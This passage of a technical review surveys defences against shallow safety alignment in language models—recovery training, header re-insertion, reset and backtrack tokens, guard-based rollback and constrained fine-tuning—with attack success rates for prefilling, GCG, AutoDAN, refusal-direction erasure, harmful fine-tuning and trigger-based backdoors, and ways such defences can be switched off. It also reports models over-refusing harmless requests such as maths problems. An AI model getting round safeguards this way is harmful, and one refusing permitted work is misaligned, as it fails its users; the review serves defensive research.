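Qi and colleagues compared their model with the original one, which had seen neither the extra refusals nor the harmful starts. To separate the two, one needs a model trained on the same refusals without harmful starts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained such a model. They used 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In the recovery version, each harmful start was 20 to 25 tokens long. The table gives the success rates of their prefilling attack:

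| Model | Original | Refusals only | Refusals after harmful starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Training on more ordinary refusals barely helped against prefilling attacks, and it made Llama-2 more vulnerable to them. Nearly all of the protection comes from examples in which the refusal follows a harmful start.

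Recovery training protects unevenly against other attacks. An attack that disguises the request as a programming task still succeeded 46.7% of the time on the recovery-trained Llama-3, 73.9% on Gemma and 92.5% on Mistral, up from 86.5% on the original Mistral. Many aligned models have a refusal direction, a pattern in their internal activations that accompanies refusals, and erasing it mostly stops them from refusing. When Xie and colleagues erased it from three recovery-trained models, the attack success rate reached between 77% and 81%. Recovery seems to use the same internal mechanism as an ordinary refusal, which fits the idea that training only makes that refusal available at more positions.

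DeepRefusal combines recovery training with erasing the refusal direction at random layers and tokens, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. On Llama-3, this cut the programming attack's success rate to 0.2%, and prefilling succeeded 0.4% of the time. When the harmful starts were left out of training, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time.

Training took about 45 minutes on a single GPU. With so little compute needed, a developer who can fine-tune the strong model may do better to train recovery into that model directly than to transfer it from a small one.

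### How far the recovery reaches

Qi and colleagues tested harmful starts of up to 40 tokens, well within the range they trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested recovery-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B on openings far longer than that range. The models could still recover well past the lengths in their training data, but the Gemma model's refusal rate fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to roughly 50% at 500, and it kept falling with depth.

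Zhang and colleagues describe this as an arms race, in which attackers can respond to each increase in training depth with a longer harmful opening. They suggest that instruction training, which rewards smooth continuation, conflicts with recovery training, which rewards an abrupt break, and that instruction training has the stronger effect once the text is long enough. They did not test this explanation. They also did not train a model on longer starts, so recovery examples spread over thousands of tokens might still produce refusals at those depths.

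The opening need not contain much useful information. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 to 200 tokens of generic text could be enough with Claude Sonnet 4. A 500-token opening from a real harmful answer may matter less in practice, because an attacker who already has one must have got it from somewhere and gains less from the rest.

The 50-token search for refusals may somewhat exaggerate the decline, because a model that wrote another hundred harmful tokens and then stopped would count as a failure.

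Recovery training also gave Gemma-2 little protection against attacks that reword the request. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 92% to 94%, and the success rates of two other such attacks fell by only 10 points each, to 60% and 78%. On Llama-2, the success rates of the same three attacks fell to between 2% and 6%. The training examples pair refusals with openly harmful requests, so a model may not apply them to requests whose purpose is hidden. That would not explain why Llama-2 did so much better.

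### Re-inserting the assistant header

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts the assistant header again in the middle of the answer, without changing the model's weights. Chat software wraps every message in special tokens, and the assistant header consists of those between the user's request and the model's answer, usually including the word "assistant" or "model". In ordinary safety training, refusals come directly after this header. If safety is tied to the start of the answer, inserting the header again can create a new start.

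In the simpler version, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the text so far. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

After 500 harmful tokens, this raised the refusal rate of the ordinary Gemma-2-9B from near zero to between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests. That rate is well above the recovery-trained version's, and reaching it required no training. Claude Sonnet 4 is available only through Anthropic's interface, so Zhang and colleagues imitated the header by adding an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant". With this message, the refusal rate stayed at 90% or more at every length up to 2,500 tokens, whereas without it the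 rate fell to between 0 and 15% as the openings grew.

The second version reads the model's internal activations at the inserted header and passes them to a linear classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless and harmful answers cut off at many points, and it distinguished the two with more than 99.5% accuracy. A classifier that read the activations at the last ordinary token did clearly worse. On nine open models, including the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, the header classifier detected nearly 100% of harmful openings at all lengths.

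That last figure needs some caution because the classifier may partly have learned a writing style. The harmful answers used to train it and the harmful openings in the test both came from GPT models that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to be harmful. Attacks through the prompt are a better check because the attacked model writes the harmful text itself. The classifier cut the average success rate of four such attacks from 76.5% to 2.0% on Gemma-2-9B and from 95.0% to 5.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Style can't explain much of that drop, so it seems that these models' activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones while the models are writing them, but that this distinction rarely leads to a refusal unless the header appears again.

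The simpler version depends much more on the model's existing safety training. The same prompt attacks succeeded against it 19.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 31.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% on Ministral-8B, and it was also weak on a distilled DeepSeek model. The classifier needs access to activations, which commercial interfaces don't provide. It can also degrade when someone fine-tunes the underlying model. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma-2, AutoDAN got past it 44% of the time. In both versions, some harmful text may reach the user before the next check. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the checks off, so the method is better suited to companies that host a model than to those that release its weights.

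It also can't be used directly for transfer. It leaves the small model's weights unchanged, so the model's next-token probabilities after a harmful start don't change either, and a method that relies on those probabilities has nothing new to transfer. A developer could run the check on the strong model instead, but the simpler version would help only if that model already began its responses to harmful requests with a refusal.

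### Reasoning models

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 recent open-weight models, including reasoning models, and found all of them vulnerable to harmful starts. Larger models were not generally less vulnerable, but the newest models showed some progress.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a harmful start can be placed in the reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five distilled DeepSeek models and had other models continue from them. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, and from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B, which is from another family.

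Their remedy, RECAP, moves recovery examples from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, so the model can learn to recover without copying a fixed refusal. The model's own samples lack harmful openings, so Peng and colleagues supply them. For half of the safety prompts, they insert up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model and let the model in training continue. They score only the final answer, compare it with other answers to the same prompt, and update the model only on the tokens it wrote after the insertion.

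On 313 harmful requests with unsafe reasoning inserted, the share of safe answers was:

| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-14B | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |

Qwen3-4B scored 80.2% with reinforcement learning alone and 99.7% with RECAP, and the result was the same whether the flawed reasoning inserted at the start came from a Qwen or a Llama model. A developer could therefore generate this reasoning once and reuse it to train models from several families.

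The protection also held up in harsher tests. When Peng and colleagues replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, the two models in the table still gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time. When they told the Llama model to start over and inserted the same unsafe reasoning again, up to three rounds in all, its safety score fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%, compared with a drop from 79.2% to 69.7% for the version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

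The model did worse when every safety prompt had a flawed start than when only some did, apparently because it got no practice in starting safe reasoning by itself. Qi and colleagues guard against the same failure by using $k=0$ for half of their examples. Longer starts helped up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined, which is reason to doubt that lengthening the training starts can extend recovery indefinitely. Inserting safe reasoning was worse than inserting nothing, since the model could earn the reward by continuing it.

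All of these scores are based only on the final answer, so a model that works out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses counts as safe, even though anyone who can insert text into the reasoning can usually read it too. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same recipe and adds a penalty for unsafe reasoning. But it generates the harmful starts for training and testing in the same way, so its tests can't measure how well the model recovers from starts generated in other ways.

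### Refusing harmless requests

A model that has learned to break off harmful answers might also break off harmless ones, or never begin them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a severe case of this when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals that followed a short affirmative opening, with Alpaca as the ordinary data. The success rate of prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI fell from 62.4% to 3.3%. But the model refused 51.2% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, up from 0.2%, and 99.9% of a hard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 4.9%.

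Xue and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless requests to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. If a training request asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, the model may learn to associate filing cabinets, or even the phrase "explain the steps", with refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests as harmless ones that kept as much of the wording as possible. With a weight of 0.2 on the safety data, recovery training raised the refusal rate on these rewrites from 22.2% to 66.9%, and on looser paraphrases from 3.2% to 31.7%.

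Replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples built from the same rewrites reduced refusals to 1.0% on the maths problems and 55.3% on the hard set, while the attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose only to 5.8%.

Harmful starts don't seem to be the main cause. When Xue and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model on ordinary refusals with Alpaca, it showed the same collapse, refusing 95.8% of the maths problems. Their recovery training also differs from the original method, because its loss rewards the model for writing the affirmative opening as well as the refusal. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3, where the training data included harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model trained with harmful starts refused 20.0% of such requests, compared with 39.5% for the model trained on refusals alone. Zhang and colleagues found almost no change in false refusals on Gemma-2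 (12.8% against 14.0% for the original model) but a clear increase on Llama-2.

Peng and colleagues address the problem by training the model to recover from overcautious reasoning as well as harmful reasoning. They insert overcautious reasoning into harmless prompts, so that the model has to abandon a refusal it has begun to justify. On XSTest, a set of safe requests with alarming keywords, reinforcement learning alone lowered the distilled Llama model's helpfulness score from 90.4% to 78.0%, while their method, RECAP, raised it to 91.9%. When they inserted flawed reasoning only into harmful prompts, the model became less helpful on harmless requests as the share of prompts with flawed reasoning grew.

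## Reset tokens: training a model to discard a harmful start

A model with recovery training can refuse halfway through a harmful answer, but the user still receives the harmful start. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind Any-Depth Alignment) gave models a way to withdraw it. They added a reset token to the vocabulary and trained models to write it once an answer has turned unsafe, and then to answer again from the beginning. When the model has finished, the software serving it deletes any reset token and everything before it, and returns the rest to the user.

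The deleted text is removed from the user's view but stays in the model's context while it writes the second answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can make the second answer safer. Their method is based on the idea that harm may be easier to recognise in a half-written answer than to foresee from the request, especially when the request is in a rare language or an encoding that safety training didn't cover.

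### Two stages of training

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B because the chat versions had already had safety training on data their developers keep private. About a tenth of the new training items (1,367) were harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. The other 12,260 were ordinary requests, each with a better and a worse answer.

In the supervised stage, they cut each unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the piece before the cut to be unsafe. A piece that is too short contains no sign of harm for the model to react to, and a complete answer would teach it to react too late. Training then minimises

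$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(\mathrm{reset},\,y^+\mid x,u)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big],$$

where $u$ is the unsafe piece and $y^+$ the safe answer. The first term makes the reset and the safe answer more likely after an unsafe start, and the second is ordinary instruction training. As with recovery examples, the unsafe piece is only context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing it.

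The second stage is DPO with two kinds of pairs. With $y^-$ for the unsafe answer, $s$ for a random opening of the safe answer, and $\succ$ for "is preferred to", they are

$$(u,\,\mathrm{reset},\,y^+)\;\succ\;y^-\qquad\text{and}\qquad y^+\;\succ\;(s,\,\mathrm{reset},\,y^-).$$

The left-hand pair rewards the model for resetting when a reset is needed. Both answers begin with the same unsafe tokens $u$, so the terms for $u$ cancel, and the objective only compares resetting with continuing after that harmful start. The first few tokens therefore can't satisfy the objective by themselves, although they can in ordinary preference training.

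The right-hand pair is meant to discourage needless resets but does so only weakly. Once $s$ cancels, the pair compares a safe continuation with a reset followed by an *unsafe* answer. A model can satisfy this preference by making unsafe answers unlikely after a reset, without resetting less often. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs in which a needless reset leads to another safe answer, but didn't try them.

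### Fewer violations, but only after preference training

They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public sets, always taking the most likely next token. Llama Guard 2 again judged the answers. The table shows how many answers were unsafe and how often the models reset:

| Training | Llama-3-8B unsafe | Llama-3-8B resets | Gemma-2-2B unsafe | Gemma-2-2B resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
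| supervised, no reset token | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
| supervised, with reset token | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| supervised and DPO, no reset token | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| supervised and DPO, with reset token | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The number of unsafe answers fell from 55 to 15 for Llama and from 110 to 63 for Gemma. DPO without the reset token made no difference, so the gain didn't come from preference training alone. Some of it may come from how the answers were scored, since the same classifier had also chosen the unsafe pieces for training. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of ten, the Llama model with resets did slightly better than its DPO counterpart (7.12 against 6.68) and the Gemma model slightly worse (4.96 against 5.20).

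Supervised training alone hardly helped, because those models almost never reset. But when Zhang and colleagues supplied an affirmative opening, the supervised Llama model reset 66.7% of the time and the Gemma model 56.7%. It seems they could reset after text someone else had supplied but rarely did so after their own harmful text. This may be because the unsafe pieces in training came from an existing dataset and not from the models themselves.

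Resetting gave a larger advantage when the software drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat services usually do. The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% for the ordinary Llama model and from 1.5% to 2.8% for the resetting one. Someone can exploit this randomness further by asking repeatedly and keeping the worst answer. With ten tries per prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the prompts and the resetting model to 16%. For Gemma, the figures were over 80% and 39%. An ordinary model tends to continue from an unlucky first word, whereas a resetting model has a chance to discard that start at every later token.

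### Delay, wasted text and needless resets

The Llama model reset on half of the safety prompts, although its counterpart without the token gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty. Most of its resets therefore probably discarded harmless text. In one example, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again at greater length.

On the safety prompts, users waited about one second longer on average for the first word of the final answer, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary requests, the model reset so rarely that throughput barely changed. Many services display text while the model is still writing, so a user could read the harmful start before the software deletes it. A provider can prevent this only by holding the text back for a while, and the figures above do not include that delay.

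A provider can also trade safety for speed by adding a constant to the reset token's logit. Lowering the logit by 5 removed most of the slowdown while keeping safety similar. Lowering it by 20, which divides the odds of a reset by about 500 million, doubled the violation rate to roughly 3%. That is still below the 5.2% rate of the model without the token, so part of the improvement may not depend on resets.

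### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues also ran four attacks against the models after DPO. One supplies an affirmative opening. GCG and AutoDAN, both familiar from the tests of recovery training, change the prompt. The last is a version of GCG with about four times the usual computing budget, which also tries to keep the reset token from appearing. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, no resets | Llama-3-8B, resets | Gemma-2-2B, no resets | Gemma-2-2B, resets |
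|---|---|---|---|---|
| affirmative opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| GCG aimed at the reset token | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

The protection is strongest when the opening of the answer is supplied to the model, which is the situation closest to the training data. Such an opening is much shorter than the harmful starts of hundreds of tokens in the Any-Depth Alignment tests, so these results do not show how far into an answer the model can still discard a harmful start.

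Under AutoDAN attacks, the Llama model failed in a different way, by resetting and then giving a harmful answer anyway. It reset in 84.5% of attempts and 37.0% of attempts succeeded, so this happened in at least 21.5% of them. Zhang and colleagues found second answers almost always safe in their ordinary tests, but that evidently doesn't hold when the prompt itself continues to steer the model towards harm. A provider could avoid the problem by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, but this would also refuse every harmless request that triggers a reset.

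The method did less well on a reasoning model. Peng and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the reset token, trained the distilled DeepSeek model Llama-8B to reset and compared it with their own method, RECAP. After a start of unsafe reasoning, the resetting model gave safe answers 67.5% of the time, well below both RECAP and a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, which scored 79.2%. On direct harmful requests, the resetting model scored 84.4% and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 96.8%, but the resetting model did better than that model on two sets of disguised requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the token's effect, because the resetting model had supervised training and DPO while the other two had reinforcement learning.

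### Replacing only the offending passage

Starting again is wasteful when only one sentence of a long answer is harmful. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of useful code and then adds a single offensive comment. The paper's model marks the problem with a backtrack token, copies the offending passage, writes a replace token and a safe substitute, and then continues the answer. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a provider can relax one kind of correction by lowering one logit, for example for a medical researcher who needs information the model would otherwise replace.

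Sel and colleagues used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model to write 128,000 questions and answers for training, in which a normal answer turns harmful and is then corrected. Their main test used 100 answers that open helpfully and break off just after a toxic passage begins. This attack succeeded 9% of the time against the retrained Gemma-2-9B, 52% against the ordinary chat version and 45% against a version with "resetting".

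That last figure is weak evidence against reset tokens. Sel and colleagues credit the resetting method they tested to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples train a model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer without deleting anything. The test also matched BSAFE's training data, which consists of toxic remarks in answers to innocent questions, whereas recovery examples train a model to refuse harmful requests.

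Copying the passage takes extra time because the model writes the harmful text twice. The copy is also part of the training target, so BSAFE rewards the model for writing harmful text, though only after a backtrack token. The reset method avoids this.

Scores on two maths tests barely changed (on GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B scored 66.4% before and 66.6% after), but the training data included practice problems for both tests, which could hide a decline elsewhere. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), found such a decline on ordinary requests. Its judge, Gemini 2.0, preferred a model trained on BSAFE-style data over a standard chat model only 28.2% of the time.

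### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The follow-up changes the tokens, the data and the training. When an answer goes wrong, the model writes one token naming the type of violation and another giving the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that text from the user's copy, and the model continues with the deleted passage still in its context. Because the model doesn't have to copy out the passage, as it does in BSAFE, a correction takes about 73 fewer tokens, which saves roughly three seconds on a hosted model. The software has to hold back only a small buffer of recent text.

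To make the new data, Sel and colleagues inserted harmful passages into good answers from the model they were going to train, so they knew exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. A model trained on these data won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard chat model, so the loss of quality had almost disappeared.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own answers, a second language model acts as a safety critic, and the reward depends on what happened:

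| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| safe answer, nothing deleted | +1 |
| harmful passage deleted, remaining answer safe and useful | +1 |
| harmful passage deleted, remaining answer unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| harmless passage deleted | −0.5 |
| harmful passage left in place | −1 |

This penalises needless deletions directly, unlike the DPO pairs for the reset token. After reinforcement learning, harmful requests from a collection of real chats succeeded 1–2% of the time across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, compared with 14–17% after supervised training alone and 24–28% for the ordinary chat models. But reinforcement learning did not help when the researchers inserted harmful text after a harmless opening, where the attack success rate was 3–7% with it and 3–6% without it. The reset token showed the same pattern. Supervised training is enough to make a model react to harmful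 text that someone else supplies, but the model seems to need practice on its own answers to react to harmful text it wrote itself.

In one model trained by Sel and colleagues, most of the added safety came from deleting harmful passages. When they prevented the model from writing any backtrack token, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 22% of a model that had reinforcement learning without the tokens. This counts against their suspicion that reinforcement learning also teaches the model to avoid harmful passages in the first place. The model has little incentive to avoid them because a harmful passage followed by a good correction receives the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout.

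They also report success rates of only 4.3% and 4.7% for GCG, but these are hard to interpret because their rates for the ordinary model match to the decimal those that Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. That model is older than the ones in their other experiments.

The method takes about 800 GPU hours per model and 300,000 supervised examples, far more than DeepRefusal needs. The critic doesn't have to be very accurate. When it was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, harmful requests still succeeded only 2–4% of the time. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and maths stayed within about half a point of the ordinary models'.

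In the more recent *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train reasoning models on their own mistakes, but without a special token. During training, a guard model checks each token of the reasoning. They cut an unsafe chain of thought at the first flagged token, store it, and later have the model continue from that point, rewarding it if the final answer is safe. They argue that a fixed collection of harmful starts, such as the one RECAP uses, covers only a small part of what can go wrong, and that a model's typical mistakes change during training, so their store drops its oldest entries as new ones arrive.

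### Rollback from outside the model

A provider can also discard harmful text without training the model. In *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the software hides the latest 40 tokens from the user while a separate guard model checks the answer every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the answer, the software deletes the hidden tokens, restores the model's internal state from 40 tokens earlier, and has the model write a replacement, up to five times.

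Reset tokens are designed this way because methods that steer every token towards safety also damage harmless answers. Hu and colleagues tried one that subtracts the scores of a deliberately unsafe model from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At full strength, it cut the share of harmful answers from 12.3% to 6.6%. But among answers that needed no correction, the share that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's fell from 64.5% to almost zero.

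Deleting and rewriting by itself lowered the share of harmful answers surprisingly little, only to 10.1%. Shallow alignment may explain this, since the text that remains after the deletion may still be a harmful start. The deleted passage is also no longer in the model's context, whereas a reset token leaves it there.

Hu and colleagues cut the share of harmful answers much further, to 4.5%, by having the model criticise the deleted text. The criticism began with an apology, and the software placed it in the answer before the model continued. In effect, the software inserts the turn towards refusal that recovery examples train into the weights. The judge preferred 56.0% of all answers to GPT-4o's, slightly fewer than the 58.3% with rewriting alone.

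Users waited for an average of 57 tokens, including 40 at the start while the buffer filled. A longer buffer was a better use of waiting time than more attempts. With one attempt and a longer buffer, the rate of harmful answers fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, while extra attempts with a short buffer stopped lowering the rate at around 4.5%. This fits the same explanation, because a longer buffer removes more of the harmful start.

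The guard model's repeated checks require extra computation. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels each token as it arrives and scores only about two points lower on accuracy than a version that reads the finished answer. Like Any-Depth Alignment, this kind of rollback adds nothing to a small model that could be transferred to a large one.

### A vocabulary entry, its logit, and software that obeys it

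Training a model to reset does change its probabilities, but it makes the model's safety depend on a single token. Adding the token is easy because many models come with unused reserved tokens. However, the token works as a reset only in a model trained to use it, and a larger model may lack the token or may never have learned its purpose. Training on the implicit reward has the same problem.

The behaviour also depends on the token's logit. Anyone who can lower it far enough can switch the resets off, so the studies of reset tokens and of BSAFE both assume that users can neither change the logit nor put the token in a prompt. Fine-tuning can also lower the logit. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned their Gemma-2-9B model on 100 harmful examples while protecting only the first few tokens, and prefilling attacks then succeeded 80.3% of the time on HEx-PHI. When they instead protected the backtrack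 tokens wherever the original model gave them a combined probability above 1%, the rate was 7.7%. This protection works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning wants to preserve the model's safety.

Finally, the software running the model has to delete the harmful start, so someone who runs the model on their own machine can still read it in the raw output. For that person, a reset at best has the same result as recovery training, where the model refuses partway through its response but the harmful start remains visible.

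Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, rely on the software even more heavily. Their token only marks an answer as harmful, and training otherwise keeps the model's continuation close to what it would have been. The provider decides what to do with the text. The software flags an answer once the token's probability passes a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model, whether or not the token has appeared. Xhonneux and colleagues don't recommend the method where users hold the weights, because a flag doesn't make a harmful answer less useful to them.

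## Fine-tuning that holds the first tokens in place

The third remedy is meant to keep a model's opening refusal intact through later fine-tuning. Unlike recovery examples and reset tokens, it does not change what the model does after a harmful start. Qi and colleagues designed it after measuring how quickly fine-tuning removes a refusal.

### How quickly the refusal disappears

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64, raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned model, measured over the fine-tuned model's answers, grew much faster at the first few tokens than at later ones. The loss and gradients were also largest at those first tokens.

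Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. Ten steps of training raised the rate to 22.1% on chat summaries and to 13.6% on database queries. Training for more than 600 steps raised the rates only slightly further. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model's habitual opening is the cause. Alignment teaches a model to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task datasets usually start with the answer itself. The model gives the datasets' openings low probability, so the first tokens produce large gradients, which may also disturb its refusals.

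Models fine-tuned on harmful examples still seem to recognise harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three models fine-tuned on 300 such examples complied with most harmful requests, yet a classifier reading their late-layer activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC that stayed above 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Fine-tuning apparently stopped recognition of harm from leading to refusal, which would explain why so few steps are enough to make the models comply.

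### A weight that shrinks as a token becomes likelier

Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to make large changes at the first tokens harder. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ at every token. Their constrained version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right],$$

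where $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO formula. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

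The two models agree at the start, so $\Delta_t=0$ and the weight is 1. If training then raises a token's log-probability by 2, making it about seven times as likely, the weight drops to 0.036 with $\beta_t=2$, and the token nearly stops contributing to training. With $\beta_t=0.1$ the weight is still 0.90. If the token becomes less likely, the weight rises above 1, up to a maximum of 2.

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 from then on. Suppose the aligned model gives the second token of a harmful answer a probability of one in 10,000. Raising that probability to one half would raise its logarithm by 8.5. The weight would then be less than one ten-millionth with $\beta_t=2$, compared with 0.60 with $\beta_t=0.1$.

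The same loss also follows from a reinforcement-learning problem in which $\beta_t$ sets the penalty for diverging from the aligned model at position $t$. The loss does not distinguish harmful openings from harmless ones, so it slows the learning of any opening that the aligned model would rarely write.

### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues tested the constraint on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT with three harmful datasets and three ordinary ones. Besides the 100 harmful examples, they used "identity shifting" data, which train the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open every answer affirmatively. The backdoor data pair harmful requests with refusals, except when a trigger phrase is present. These are the attack success rates:

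| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

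The models still learned the ordinary tasks. The scores below are accuracy for maths and, for the other two, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer:

| Task | Llama-2 before | ordinary | constrained | Gemma before | ordinary | constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat summaries | 25.5% | 51.7% | 50.1% | 36.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| database queries | 14.9% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 88.0% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
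| GSM8K maths | 25.5% | 41.7% | 37.4% | 28.5% | 63.3% | 63.6% |

The clearest drawback is on GSM8K, where constrained fine-tuning improved Llama's accuracy only about three quarters as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The constraint did not reduce Gemma's improvement on GSM8K.

Part of the safety gain comes from something else. Because the weight is 1 at the start, the constraint doesn't restrain the very first steps, which do the most damage. Qi and colleagues therefore used the gradual rise in learning rate mentioned earlier, but only in the constrained runs in these tables. A separate comparison on Llama-2 isolates this warm-up:

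| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

On ordinary data, almost all the benefit comes from the warm-up. The constraint is worth its drawbacks mainly when the data contain harmful examples, and even then it needs the warm-up.

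The strength of the constraint also has to vary across token positions. With $\beta_t=0.1$ at every position, fine-tuning on the harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 86.2%. With $\beta_t=2$ at every position, the rate was 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%.

### The refusal stays shallow

The constraint protects a shallow refusal but does not deepen it. It keeps the fine-tuned model close to the aligned model, so if the aligned model continues a harmful answer after a harmful start, a fine-tuned model that matches it perfectly will too.

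In practice the fine-tuned copy can do much worse than the original. In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets and tested it with answers prefilled with three harmful tokens. The original model gave safe answers 90.3% of the time. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model did so 47.0% of the time without the constraint and 50.3% with it. After fine-tuning on chat summaries, the rates were 30.6% without the constraint and 36.1% with it. This makes sense, because the loss only covers openings that occur in the fine-tuning data. Constraining the first words of a maths answer doesn't directly limit what the model does three tokens into a harmful one.

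Liu and colleagues also found almost no benefit on direct requests after training on chat summaries (69.7% safe answers against 69.1%), whereas Qi and colleagues had found a large one. Liu and colleagues list no warm-up in their training settings, which could explain the difference.

A deeply aligned model would also need protection at later tokens, but the collapse on GSM8K suggests that simply extending the strong constraint to those tokens would hurt task performance too much. Qi and colleagues also applied the constraint to their recovery-trained model, but the results were not consistently better.

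Like the protection for backtrack tokens, the method works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. A company that fine-tunes a model on data its customers upload can do this, because it controls the loss.

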